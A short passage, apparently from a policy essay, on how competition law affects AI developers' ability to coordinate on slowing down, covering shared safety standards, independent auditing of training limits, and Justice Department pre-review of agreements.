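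Developers can still cooperate in some ways. Courts treat shared safety standards more leniently than limits on output, and competitors may jointly ask the government for a law that slows them all down. They can also reduce the risk of exchanging commercial secrets by giving training schedules and loss figures to an independent auditor, who tells the others only whether a company has kept within its limit.

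Competition law makes it harder to tell whether a developer means it when it says it would slow down if others did. A committed developer might hesitate to make an agreement because of the legal risk, and one that is only pretending could use that risk as an excuse. But companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement, so observers can ask a developer whether it has submitted a specific plan for review and, if not, why.
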